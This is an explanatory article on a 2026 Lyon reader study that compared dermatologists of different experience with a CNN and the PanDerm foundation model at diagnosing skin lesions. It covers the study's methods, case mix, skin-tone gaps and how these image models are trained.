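# Expert dermatologists and AI foundation models in skin cancer diagnosis: how the 2026 comparison was made and what it shows

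## What the study compared and what it found

The Lyon study compared how well doctors and artificial intelligence (AI) systems diagnose skin cancer from images. A team led by Julien Anriot and Luc Thomas, of Claude Bernard University Lyon 1 in France, published it online in *JAMA Dermatology* on 3 June 2026. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 652 physicians and three AI systems on cases from a pool of 1,117. Each case showed a lesion (any distinct spot, mole, growth or sore on the skin), and the doctor or AI system had to put it in one of nine diagnostic categories.

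The study measured nine-way accuracy, the share of cases assigned to the correct one of nine categories. The most experienced doctors, those with more than ten years of dermoscopy, scored highest, averaging 74.2%. Dermoscopy is the examination of a lesion through an illuminated magnifier that shows structures below the surface. The average for all the doctors was 65.9%. PanDerm scored 72.2% using dermoscopic images alone. It is a foundation model, a large network that its makers first trained on a great many mostly unlabelled images and then adapted to particular tasks. A multimodal version, which also used patient details and clinical photographs (ordinary photographs of the lesion and the skin around it), scored 66.3%. A convolutional neural network (CNN), the older kind of image-recognition network, scored lowest at 56.7%. Image-only PanDerm had the best overall score on the simpler question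 of whether a lesion was benign or malignant.

The medical press covered the study through the summer, from HealthDay (2026) on the day of publication to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) on 20 July. A Practical Dermatology item of 4 June, which Dermatology Times cites, reported that the AI model outperformed early-career physicians, while The ASCO Post's headline was *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Both headlines are accurate because the doctors' scores varied widely with experience. Those with less than a year of dermoscopy experience scored 59.1%, not far above the CNN. Image-only PanDerm outscored doctors with less than three years of experience and roughly tied with those who had three to ten.

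### Skin cancers and the lesions that resemble them

Melanoma starts in melanocytes, the cells that make the skin's pigment. It accounts for only about 1% of skin cancers in the United States but causes the most skin cancer deaths, according to *Melanoma*, a patient page from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US cancer registry programme SEER, estimates 112,000 new melanoma cases and 8,510 deaths for 2026. In France, Champel, Sei and Anriot put melanoma's share of skin cancers much higher, at 10%. Some of that difference may come from how cases are counted, since US registries do not require doctors to report the more common skin cancers.

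Those more common cancers are basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The National Cancer Institute's *Skin Cancer Screening (PDQ®)* cites an estimate of 5.4 million combined cases among 3.3 million people in the United States in 2012, and says their outlook is substantially better than melanoma's. According to the patient foundation HealthTree, a basal cell carcinoma may look like a pearly bump or a sore that keeps healing and coming back, and a squamous cell carcinoma may look like a rough, scaly patch or a crusted growth, though either can look quite different from one person to the next.

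Several harmless lesions look much like these cancers. Moles, which doctors call naevi, also consist of melanocytes and so can share melanoma's colours. Seborrhoeic keratoses are harmless warty growths that a melanoma can resemble. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), by the dermatologist Magnus Lynch, opens with a thin invasive melanoma on an ear that two AI chatbots mistook for a seborrhoeic keratosis. Watching existing moles is not enough to catch melanoma. In a meta-analysis that the National Cancer Institute cites, only 29% of melanomas had grown from a mole, and the rest had appeared on previously unmarked skin.

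Dermoscopy helps because glare from the outermost layer of skin hides much of the useful information just beneath it. A dermatoscope magnifies the skin and reduces the glare, using either a fluid between lens and skin or a polarising filter. According to *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* (2026), this reveals pigment networks, blood vessel patterns and other structures down to the top of the dermis, the skin's second layer. *Review of Non-Invasive Imaging Technologies for Cutaneous Melanoma* (2025) notes that melanomas tend to be asymmetrical and contain many colours. In the studies gathered in *Non‐invasive Imaging Modalities for Breslow Thickness Estimation in Melanoma* (2026), a bluish-white haze over the lesion, shiny white lines and irregular vessels were associated with thicker tumours, while a visible pigment network was more common in thin ones. People with little practice misread what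 they see, which is why the Lyon team sorted its doctors by years of dermoscopy experience.

Looking at a lesion, however clearly, can only suggest that it is cancer. To find out, a doctor does a biopsy, removing some or all of the lesion so that a pathologist can examine the tissue under a microscope. This examination, called histopathology, is usually the standard for the correct diagnosis. Doctors have checklists to help them decide which lesions to biopsy, but they still sometimes leave a cancer in place or remove a harmless spot.

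A missed melanoma can kill, whereas a missed basal cell carcinoma usually does far less harm. In SEER data, five-year relative survival, which leaves out deaths from other causes, is 100% for melanoma that has not spread from where it began, 76% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 34% once it has spread to distant parts of the body. Better treatment has raised survival with metastatic melanoma, which *Cancer statistics, 2026* puts at 35%, up from 16% in the mid-1990s. The differences between stages somewhat overstate the benefit of early diagnosis, because some early melanomas would never have spread. The National Cancer Institute cites work attributing much of the rise in US diagnoses between 1986 and 2001 to this kind of overdiagnosis, and finds too little evidence to say whether screening the general population saves lives. Still, for a patient whose melanoma is already growing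 deeper into the skin, the worst diagnostic mistake is to call it harmless.

A needless biopsy leaves the patient with a wound, a scar and an anxious wait. There is little evidence on how serious these harms are. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Skin Cancer* relies on a small German study for cosmetic harm, in which 27 patients rated 4 of 56 shave-biopsy sites as poor six months later. It is easier to establish how many people are affected. In a German screening pilot that the National Cancer Institute describes, doctors cut out 28 lesions for every melanoma they found, and 52 for every melanoma in men aged 20 to 34. Some of the other lesions were other kinds of cancer, but most of the biopsies found no cancer.

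### Reader studies, sensitivity and specificity

The Lyon study is a reader study, a test in which people (called readers), and often AI systems, diagnose a fixed set of recorded cases from images. The organisers already know the answers, so they can score every diagnosis against the same key. They can also show a rare tumour to hundreds of doctors who might otherwise wait years to see one. Each test in Lyon had 100 cases, drawn at random from the pool in a way that kept a mix of case types. The 652 doctors completed 1,092 tests between March 2023 and August 2025, so some took more than one.

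A reader cannot touch the lesion or look over the rest of the patient's skin, and may answer differently because a wrong answer harms nobody. According to *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (2022), most earlier tests of AI against dermatologists used selected cases and gave the readers little clinical information, which made the results hard to apply to practice.

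Two measures describe how well a reader separates malignant lesions from benign ones. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the reader calls malignant. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that the reader calls benign. Suppose a doctor looks at 100 lesions, 20 of them malignant, and answers as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Doctor says malignant | Doctor says benign |
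|---|---|---|
| 20 malignant lesions | 17 | 3 |
| 80 benign lesions | 24 | 56 |

The doctor's sensitivity is 17 out of 20, or 85%, and the specificity is 56 out of 80, or 70%. If every lesion the doctor calls malignant goes to biopsy, 24 patients have an unnecessary biopsy and three cancers go undiagnosed. A more cautious colleague might catch 19 of the 20 cancers but clear only 40 of the 80 benign lesions, for a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. The colleague would find two more cancers but send 16 more patients for unnecessary biopsies. This colleague may be no better at diagnosis, because calling more lesions malignant raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so the two figures should be read together.

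Müller, Wolber and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative and complementary diagnostic value of dermatoscopy and clinical close-up photography*, had 283 participants diagnose 1,567 lesions, each with a dermoscopic image and a clinical close-up shown in randomised order. Sensitivity was 85.0% from the dermoscopic image alone and 74.2% from the close-up alone, while specificity was 66.8% and 71.9%. Comparing sensitivity at a fixed specificity helps show whether dermoscopy improves diagnosis or only makes people more likely to suspect cancer. Reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, did this for basal cell carcinoma in patients seen in person. *From the Cochrane Library* reports that, with specificity fixed at 80%, their model predicted a sensitivity of 79% for the naked eye and 93% with dermoscopy added, so dermoscopy does improve diagnosis for at least that cancer.

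Nine-way accuracy measures how often a reader picks the correct diagnosis from nine categories. A reader who labels a basal cell carcinoma as a squamous cell carcinoma gets no credit, even though they correctly called it malignant and would send the patient for the biopsy they need. Mistaking a seborrhoeic keratosis for a mole also counts as an error, though it does no harm. An AI system can therefore be worse than the experts at naming lesions and still do well at distinguishing malignant lesions from benign ones.

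### Who ran the study and why

The study grew out of a question that students asked Thomas, a professor of dermatology who works mainly on the early diagnosis of skin cancer. In a talk for HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, he recalled them asking whether they still had to learn the complicated dermoscopic criteria for melanoma, with all their exceptions, now that AI could apply them. He compared this to giving up on spelling because computers have spellcheckers. He also thought most contests between doctors and AI were "kind of unfair to human beings" because their set-up was little like a consultation with a real patient.

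His group already had a suitable test, the Test of Dermoscopy for International Validation (TODIV), an online examination that doctors can use to assess their own skill. In *Taking an Online Dermoscopy Test Improves the Practice*, a short paper on general practitioners who took the test, Anriot, Durand and colleagues (2026) say they created it. TODIV supplied both the cases and the doctors' answers for the Lyon study. Thomas then persuaded AI researchers to run their systems on the same cases.

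Four of the Lyon paper's eleven authors (Siyuan Yan, Zongyuan Ge, Philipp Tschandl and Harald Kittler) also co-wrote *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PanDerm. That paper included three reader studies, all favourable to PanDerm. In one of them, PanDerm beat clinicians by 10.2% at spotting early melanoma from images taken over time. Three other Lyon authors, Anriot, Thomas and Camille Andremasse, are among the makers of TODIV. The Lyon paper was therefore written jointly by people who made the test and people who built the strongest AI model tested.

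Both sides had a stake in the result. Thomas teaches dermoscopy and suspected from the start that earlier contests had favoured AI, so a win for the experts suited him. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, quotes the paper's warning against "overconfident mainstream narratives" about AI and its call for doctors to keep learning dermoscopy. PanDerm's makers wanted their model to score well, but they were also best placed to make sure it ran properly, which removes one common worry about such contests, that the organisers mishandled an unfamiliar system. HealthDay adds that several authors disclosed ties to the biopharmaceutical industry, though it is hard to see which side those ties would favour.

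The opposed interests of PanDerm's makers and the Lyon dermatologists only partly protect against a biased result. The dermatologists had developed their test years earlier for students, so they cannot have designed it to disadvantage PanDerm. But they did design it around skills they teach, and most of the doctors who took it were French. That familiarity could account for some of the experts' lead, and the reported results do not rule this out. Both groups also published findings that were awkward for them. PanDerm's makers reported that its multimodal version, meant to resemble a full consultation, did worse than the image-only one. The dermatologists reported that an AI system working from a single kind of image had matched colleagues with three to ten years' experience.

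## Choosing the cases: what makes a test realistic

Each of the 1,117 TODIV cases has at least one clinical photograph and one dermoscopic image, together with the patient's details, risk factors and the history of the lesion. Anriot and colleagues explain that they used images and clinical records from an existing group of patients rather than recruiting patients for the test.

According to The ASCO Post, the collection differs from those in many earlier AI studies because its makers deliberately included uncommon and hard-to-diagnose lesions and kept images of uneven quality, like those doctors take in ordinary practice. In his talk for HMP Global Learning Network, Thomas said that besides melanomas and moles, the cases included other skin cancers, benign growths with and without pigment, and very rare tumours such as Merkel cell carcinoma. This fast-growing cancer can look like an unremarkable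 red or purple lump.

The study's abstract leaves out the names of the nine categories, the share of malignant cases and how the team established each correct diagnosis. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) details the categories and methods of a comparable test, the 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a large public archive of dermoscopic images. Eight of its categories were melanoma, moles, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis (a rough, sun-damaged patch that can turn into cancer), benign keratosis, dermatofibroma (a harmless firm nodule) and vascular lesions. The ninth held everything else.

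The ISIC organisers relied on histopathology for every malignant lesion and every biopsied benign one. Doctors leave many harmless lesions in place, so for those the organisers accepted unanimous agreement among at least three experts, monitoring over time, or confocal microscopy, a way of imaging cells in living skin. Requiring the experts to be unanimous tends to favour benign lesions with a typical appearance. The organisers also left out borderline melanocytic lesions, which even pathologists find hard to classify. The unanimity rule and this exclusion make the reference diagnoses more reliable, but they also make the test easier.

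### Earlier contests between dermatologists and AI

The contests that Thomas thought unfair go back to 2017, when Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *Nature* that a CNN trained on about 130,000 images had matched 21 dermatologists. The CNN and the dermatologists only had to distinguish carcinomas from seborrhoeic keratoses, and melanomas from moles.

Other teams soon ran similar contests with dermoscopic images. *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging for Early Detection of Melanoma* lists two in which people and a CNN had to tell melanomas from moles in 100 images. In one, the CNN had an AUC of 0.86 and 58 dermatologists averaged 0.79. AUC is the chance that a reader or system rates a randomly chosen malignant lesion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In the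 other, the CNN outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists. *What is AI?*, a review of AI in dermatology, reports that when the researchers in this second contest set the CNN to the dermatologists' sensitivity of 74.1%, its specificity was 86.5%, against 60% for the dermatologists.

A reader who knows that every image shows either a melanoma or a mole has a much simpler job than a doctor in a clinic. Early evidence suggests that experts do not catch up with AI as the number of possible answers grows. *The Role of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches for the Detection of Skin Cancer* describes a comparison between a CNN and 112 German dermatologists. When the dermatologists had to choose among five diagnoses, their sensitivity was 56.5% and their specificity 89.0%. At the same sensitivity, the CNN's specificity was 98.8%. The CNN did better than the dermatologists on every diagnosis except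 basal cell carcinoma.

The largest of these contests used seven categories. Teams entered their algorithms in ISIC's 2018 challenge, and 511 people recruited through the World Dermoscopy Congress diagnosed images from the same test in batches of 30. The participants included dermatologists, trainees and general practitioners. Philipp Tschandl, Harald Kittler and colleagues published the comparison in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2019. Experts with more than ten years' experience averaged about 19 correct answers out of 30, while the three best algorithms averaged about 25. The algorithms' lead shrank on images from clinics that had supplied no training data.

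That weakness shaped the 2019 challenge, which Tschandl and Kittler, who later co-wrote the Lyon paper, also helped to run. The organisers gave competitors 25,331 training images from Vienna and Barcelona and tested the algorithms on 8,238 others. The Vienna images came mainly from a well-controlled collection used in the previous challenge, while the Barcelona images were more varied and closer to everyday practice. Some test lesions had diagnoses that did not appear in the training images, and the algorithms were supposed to put these in the ninth category rather than in one of the eight used in training.

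Sixty-four teams took part. The organisers scored each algorithm by averaging its share of correct answers in each category, so a rare diagnosis counted as much as a common one. The best algorithm scored 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona images. Barcelona had also supplied training images, so an unfamiliar hospital cannot explain the drop. Unfamiliar diagnoses explain only a little of it. The median score across all submissions was 68% on the Vienna images, 49% on the Barcelona images without the unfamiliar diagnoses, and 42% with them.

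Most of the loss therefore came from the images and lesions themselves. The top 25 algorithms recognised 83% of moles that had brown pigment but only 35% of those without it. They recognised 71% of melanomas with brown pigment and 46% of those without it. Accuracy fell to 35% for moles with a crust. A collection of clean images of typical lesions contains few such cases, so an algorithm scores higher on it than it would in a clinic.

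Eighteen dermatologists diagnosed images from the 2019 test, and the three best algorithms beat them on most of the eight familiar diagnoses, scoring 91% to 70% on basal cell carcinoma and 76% to 56% on moles. The dermatologists did clearly better only on lesions outside those eight, where they were right 26% of the time and the algorithms 6%. Most of these lesions were scars or inflamed skin, yet the top 25 algorithms called 47% of the whole group malignant. Combalia and colleagues suggest that colour misled the algorithms, since scars and inflamed skin are often pink, as are basal cell carcinomas.

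These results support part of Thomas's complaint. Difficult images lower an algorithm's score, but the dermatologists had a clear advantage only where the algorithms had no examples to learn from. Rare tumours may have helped the Lyon experts in the same way. The Lyon ranking also has a precedent. *The Role of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches* mentions an earlier system that identified more cases correctly than general dermatologists did but fewer than experts with over ten years' experience.

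### How the mix of cases changes a score

An accuracy score depends on which lesions the organisers choose as well as on the skill of whoever diagnoses them. Suppose a doctor correctly names 80% of common lesions and 60% of rare ones, while an AI system correctly names 90% of the common ones and 30% of the rare ones. On two tests of 100 cases, they would score as follows (the numbers are invented):

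| | 90 common lesions, 10 rare | 60 common lesions, 40 rare |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 78% | 72% |
| AI system | 84% | 66% |

The AI system wins the first test by six points and loses the second by six, even though neither side's ability has changed. If 25 of the 100 lesions were rare, both would score 75%.

In the Lyon study, the most experienced doctors beat image-only PanDerm by two points on a collection that deliberately included rare and atypical lesions. If PanDerm is weaker on those lesions, it could have come out ahead on a set with the mix of lesions seen in an ordinary clinic. The overall scores can't confirm this, because they don't show how the experts and PanDerm compared on rare lesions alone. Drawing each TODIV test at random from the pool makes the tests comparable with one another, but it doesn't make the pool's mix of lesions match that of an ordinary clinic.

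Yan and colleagues, who made PanDerm, also chose their mix of cases. In one of their reader studies, they showed people batches of ten images from the 2018 ISIC test. Each batch had three moles, two melanomas and one example of each of five other diagnoses, so one image in five was a melanoma and a dermatofibroma appeared as often as a basal cell carcinoma. In the German screening pilot, melanomas were far rarer than that, even among the lesions that doctors found suspicious enough to remove. Organisers have a good reason to add melanomas, since a batch of ten in natural proportions would often have none. But the percentage of correct answers on such a test is a poor predictor of how often a doctor or AI system would be right in a clinic.

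In the 2019 ISIC challenge, the top 25 algorithms recognised 99.0% of the moles but none of the melanomas in images from one source. The organisers think the uneven numbers of moles and melanomas in the different sources probably caused this. An overall percentage can be misleading in such cases, because an algorithm tested almost entirely on moles could miss every melanoma and still score close to 99%.

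The mix of conditions also changes when a clinic adopts a system developed elsewhere. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) studied a dermatology model moved from telemedicine cases to photographs that patients and clinicians had taken in a new setting. As their title indicates, they sought to correct for the different mix of conditions.

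### Recorded images and live patients

The ASCO Post and Dermatology Times both put "real-world" in their headlines. The paper's own title, *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, is more cautious and fits the study better. The lesions and the flaws in the photographs were real, but the doctors who took the test did not meet the patients.

Someone taking TODIV has to choose a category from what is on the screen. In a clinic, a doctor can also feel a lesion's firmness and texture, which helps with actinic keratoses because they are often easier to feel than to see. The doctor can look at the rest of the skin too. A dark, irregular mole is less worrying on someone who has twenty like it than on someone whose other moles are all small and pale. If the doctor is still unsure, they can photograph the lesion and check it again in three months.

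The test also leaves out the search for the lesion. Every case starts with a spot that somebody has already picked out and photographed through a dermatoscope, whereas in a clinic the doctor first has to notice that spot among all the others. The scores therefore don't account for cancers that a doctor would have overlooked, or for an AI system's inability to find them without a person holding the camera.

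The missing examination probably disadvantages doctors more than AI systems, which could not have touched the patient anyway. *Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant skin neoplasms* offers some evidence. Across 10,315 cases, doctors who had seen the patients gave the correct exact diagnosis 65.4% of the time, averaged over the different diagnoses, compared with 42.6% for an algorithm working from photographs. When 44 dermatologists each judged malignancy from images of 30 cases, the algorithm did about as well as they did. Because the first comparison tested exact diagnosis and the second tested judgements of malignancy, the live examination may account for only part of the doctors' lead in the first.

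If the same holds for the Lyon experts, their two-point lead understates the advantage they would have in person. This bias would be opposite to the one from the surplus of rare lesions, and the study gives no way to tell which is larger. Finding out would take prospective studies, which enrol patients before anyone knows the diagnosis. Brinker (2026) reviewed such studies for melanoma.

### Skin tone

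The patients in the Lyon study were largely of European ancestry, and the researchers acknowledged that darker skin was underrepresented. Many of the image collections used to train AI have the same gap. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (Nijjer, Bui and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 80% of the images in two widely used collections show disease on white skin. The organisers of the 2019 ISIC challenge could not measure the effect of skin tone because nobody had labelled the images for it.

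Nijjer and colleagues tested SkinGPT-4, a language model that describes and diagnoses skin photographs, on 300 cases from people with a range of skin tones. Its diagnostic accuracy differed by 10 percentage points between the lightest and darkest skin. The cases were eczema, psoriasis and other common conditions, and only a few dermatologists judged the answers, so the gap may be a different size for skin cancer.

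A more encouraging result comes from *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer detection and classification for clinical environment*, which describes an app for 40 skin conditions. The app was right 76.9% of the time on stored images and 75.1% of the time in a clinical study of patients of colour. This comparison is between stored images and live use, so it cannot show that the app worked equally well on light and dark skin. It does show that a model can keep most of its accuracy when the patients have darker skin.

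Doctors, too, tend to be more accurate on the skin types they know best, as *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) notes. More cases on dark skin might therefore have lowered the scores of the mostly French doctors as well as PanDerm's. The existing cases cannot show whose scores would have fallen further.

McNulty quotes the researchers as saying that the malignant lesions missed by both versions of PanDerm seemed to be mostly acral, meaning on the hands and feet, including the palms, soles and nails. The researchers suspect that public training collections contain too few acral melanomas. These make up a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin, who seldom get the kinds linked to sun exposure. A system that misses acral melanoma could therefore do the most harm to patients with darker skin, whom TODIV largely leaves out.

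### Images that both experts and AI get wrong

Nobody in the Lyon study had a near-perfect average, and some of the errors may have been unavoidable. To look for lesions that everyone misdiagnoses, Cino and colleagues trained CNNs of five designs on the 25,331 training images from the 2019 ISIC challenge. They divided the images into five parts and rotated them, so that they could test networks on every image without having trained those networks on it. All the networks misclassified the same 823 images. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have had no more than about three in common.

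The networks had learned from the same collection, so the hard images might have been hard only for them. The researchers therefore showed 190 of the hard images, along with 80 that every network had diagnosed correctly, to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience. The dermatologists were right on 29.6% of the hard images and 66.2% of the others. Their majority diagnosis was correct for 90% of the melanomas in the easier group. In the hard group, it was correct for only 53% of the melanomas and none of the basal cell carcinomas. The dermatologists also agreed with one another less often on the hard images.

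Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the failures on the hard images. The researchers could trace the label's source for 254 of these images, and histopathology had confirmed 245 of those labels. Blur explains some of the failures. The dermatologists flagged 18 of the 270 images as too poor to diagnose, and poor images were more common in the hard group. The researchers do not settle on a cause for the remaining failures. They recommend testing AI on patients whom doctors have examined in person, since touch and context may allow a diagnosis when the image alone does not.

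The 823 images are about 3% of the collection, so at least one network correctly diagnosed each of the other 97%. No single network could be expected to reach that figure, because nobody knows in advance which one to trust on a given image. Still, the dermatologists didn't use all the information in the images. They misdiagnosed about a third of the easier group, which every network had diagnosed correctly. So the Lyon experts' 74.2% may not be the best anyone could achieve from the TODIV images.

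It is, however, close to what experts achieve when other dermatologists send them images for a second opinion. Marchetti, Dalle and colleagues, including Thomas, looked back at 290 such requests in *Diagnostic Concordance in Tertiary (Dermatologists-to-Experts) Teledermoscopy*. The experts' diagnosis fully matched the final diagnosis, based on histopathology or follow-up, in 202 cases (69.7%). These experts did not choose from nine fixed categories, so the comparison with the Lyon score is only rough. But it suggests that TODIV is about as hard for experts as the cases that other dermatologists send them.

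The answer key also limits the test, because pathologists can disagree about what they see under the microscope. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma and melanocytic tumors* (2025), eight specialist pathologists each classified the same 800 lesions as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole or something else. When pathologists disagree about a lesion, a doctor or AI system can be marked wrong for an answer that some of them would have accepted. Keeping such lesions makes a test more like clinical practice, but a score of 100% would then require matching one pathologist's diagnosis even where another would have chosen differently.

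## Choosing the AI models and preparing them for the test

The Lyon team deliberately chose AI systems from different stages of the technology's development, as Thomas explained in his talk for HMP Global Learning Network. The scores of the CNN and PanDerm depended on the images each was trained on as well as on its design.

### How a CNN classifies a lesion

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. A CNN passes filters over this grid, each of which is a smaller grid of numbers, often three by three. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. The sum is large wherever the image contains the pattern the filter matches, such as a dark edge, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer of filters runs over those maps and picks out combinations of patterns.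 After dozens of layers, a filter may respond to something as complex as a pigment network. Training sets the filters' values, so nobody designs them by hand.

The network then condenses its maps into a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers, produces 2,048 features for each image. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) removed the last layer of a ResNet-50 that could sort lesions into eight classes and used the features themselves to compare skin conditions.

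That last layer is the classification head. For each diagnosis, it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the scores are 2 for melanoma, 1 for a mole and 0 for a seborrhoeic keratosis, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the network's answer is melanoma.

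Training requires images with known diagnoses. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct diagnosis. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the lesion is a melanoma and 2.41 if it is a seborrhoeic keratosis. The training program adjusts every filter and weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over thousands of images.

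The ASCO Post describes the Lyon CNN only as a first-generation network, but it was almost certainly a ResNet-50 trained on about 39,000 images in nine classes. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) used that ResNet-50 for comparison in *DermFM-Zero*, when they tested PanDerm's successor on the same 1,117 TODIV cases. Anriot and Thomas were among the co-authors. The ResNet-50 scored 9.6 points below the clinicians' average of 66.3%, or 56.7%, which is exactly what the CNN scored in the Lyon study.

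This ResNet-50 runs in Ypsono, a free online tool. The International Dermoscopy Society lists Ypsono among the apps of the Medical University of Vienna, where the Lyon co-authors Tschandl and Kittler work. On Ypsono's page, the university describes it as an educational tool that uses neural networks from the scientific literature, and warns that it is not a medical product. If this is the Lyon CNN, its low score is weak evidence of how well the best CNNs can perform. Image-only PanDerm scored 15.5 points higher than the Lyon CNN, but the two systems differed in both design and the amount of training data, so the gap does not measure the general advantage of foundation models.

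### How PanDerm learned from unlabelled images

Labelled images are scarce because somebody has to establish each diagnosis, often with a biopsy. Unlabelled ones are much easier to collect. Yan and colleagues assembled about 2.15 million of them from 11 sources to train PanDerm:

| Kind of image | Share | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Total-body tiles | 35.3% | Single lesions, cropped from photographs of the whole body |
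| Pathology tiles | 25.4% | Small squares of removed tissue under a microscope |
| Clinical photographs | 21.4% | A lesion and the skin around it |
| Dermoscopic images | 17.9% | A lesion seen through a dermatoscope |

Fewer than one in five of the two million images that Thomas mentioned in his talk were dermoscopic, the kind that the image-only version used in the Lyon test. There were still about 384,000 of these, roughly ten times as many images as in the Ypsono network's whole training set. Practically all of them came from Australia and New Zealand, most from a collection that more than 150 clinics there had built up over 15 years. The 11 sources do not include TODIV, so PanDerm had not been trained on the test images at this stage.

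PanDerm learned from these images by self-supervised training, in which the training task is made from the images themselves. The training program divides an image into small square patches and hides half of them. It passes the visible half to the encoder, the part of PanDerm that turns images into features. The encoder is a ViT-large, a large version of the vision transformer. It has 24 blocks of layers and describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. A CNN's early filters cover only a few neighbouring pixels, whereas each block of a transformer can relate any patch to any other. This could help PanDerm detect signs like asymmetry, which requires comparing opposite sides of a lesion.

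A smaller network, the regressor, then predicts the features of the hidden patches from those of the visible ones. It predicts features rather than the missing pixels because exact pixels include many details that are irrelevant to a diagnosis, such as the position of every hair, while features can summarise texture, colour and shape.

To correct these predictions, the training program needs a target. A third network, called the teacher, supplies it. PanDerm's teacher is CLIP, a general-purpose network that OpenAI had trained to match 400 million internet images with their captions. CLIP processes the complete image, with nothing hidden, and produces its own features for every patch. The program then adjusts PanDerm to bring its features closer to CLIP's. In symbols, it minimises

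loss = Σ D(p, t) over the visible patches + Σ D(p, t) over the hidden patches

where p is PanDerm's list of features for a patch, t is CLIP's list for the same patch and D is the distance between them. Yan, Li and colleagues, who trained PanDerm's successor in the same way, used cosine distance. It treats the two lists as arrows and is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

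PanDerm's teacher, CLIP, was trained mostly on images of everyday objects. Yan and colleagues also tried versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained on biomedical or dermatological images, but the general one worked better. They suggest that the specialised versions had learned from too few images. PanDerm also became more accurate than its teacher on dermatological tasks. CLIP's features give it a rich way of describing any image, and the exercise with hidden patches makes it apply that description to skin. To predict the missing half of a mole, the encoder has to learn how pigment and borders usually continue.

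The encoder had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, before it went through the skin images 500 times. Those passes took four high-end graphics processors a little over five days.

### Fitting PanDerm to nine diagnoses

After this training, PanDerm can turn an image of a lesion into a list of 1,024 features, but it cannot name a diagnosis. Its developers discard the regressor and the teacher, keep the encoder and add a classification head like the one on a CNN. Training the model to diagnose requires labelled images, which can be used in two main ways.

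Linear probing trains only the head and leaves the encoder unchanged. For nine categories, the head has 9 × 1,024 weights and nine constants, or 9,225 numbers in all. Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder, which has about 304 million numbers. This can adapt the features to the task, but with few labelled images the model may memorise them instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Yan and colleagues found that linear probing did about as well as fine-tuning on PanDerm, which suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed from the unlabelled images. They still chose fine-tuning for some harder tasks, including two of their reader studies.

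The fitted model also has to give its answers in the test's own categories. Yan, Li and colleagues list TODIV's nine:

- melanoma
- mole
- basal cell carcinoma
- squamous cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis
- seborrhoeic keratosis or solar lentigo (a flat brown sun spot)
- dermatofibroma
- haemangioma or angiokeratoma (both harmless growths of blood vessels)
- other benign lesions
- other malignant lesions

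Public collections divide lesions differently. BCN20000, a dermoscopic collection that PanDerm's makers had used to test the model, also has nine categories, but it separates squamous cell carcinoma from actinic keratosis, and seborrhoeic keratosis from solar lentigo. A team that fits a model to such labels has to merge some of them, and the answer can depend on whether it does so before or after picking the most probable label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a lesion a 35% probability of being a melanoma, 25% for squamous cell carcinoma, 20% for actinic keratosis and 20% for a mole. Picking the most probable label first gives melanoma, but adding the probabilities for squamous cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis first gives the merged category, at 45%.

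The two "other" categories are harder to handle. BCN20000 has no equivalent of either, so a model trained only on its labels could never choose them and would get every Merkel cell carcinoma wrong. To avoid this, the team would need labelled examples of miscellaneous tumours, or a rule for choosing "other" when no known diagnosis is likely. The algorithms in the 2019 ISIC challenge recognised very few unfamiliar lesions as unfamiliar, so such a rule is hard to get right.

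The summaries of the Lyon study leave out how the team fitted PanDerm to the nine categories and which labelled images it used, but the researchers' explanations of PanDerm's errors offer some clues. McNulty quotes them as suspecting that clinical photographs failed to help the multimodal version because of a distribution shift, meaning a difference between a model's training data and its test data. PanDerm had trained on close-up photographs, while TODIV's were "more distant, complex". That explanation, like their suspicion about the missed acral melanomas, makes most sense if the labelled images came from other collections and the team kept the TODIV cases for the test.

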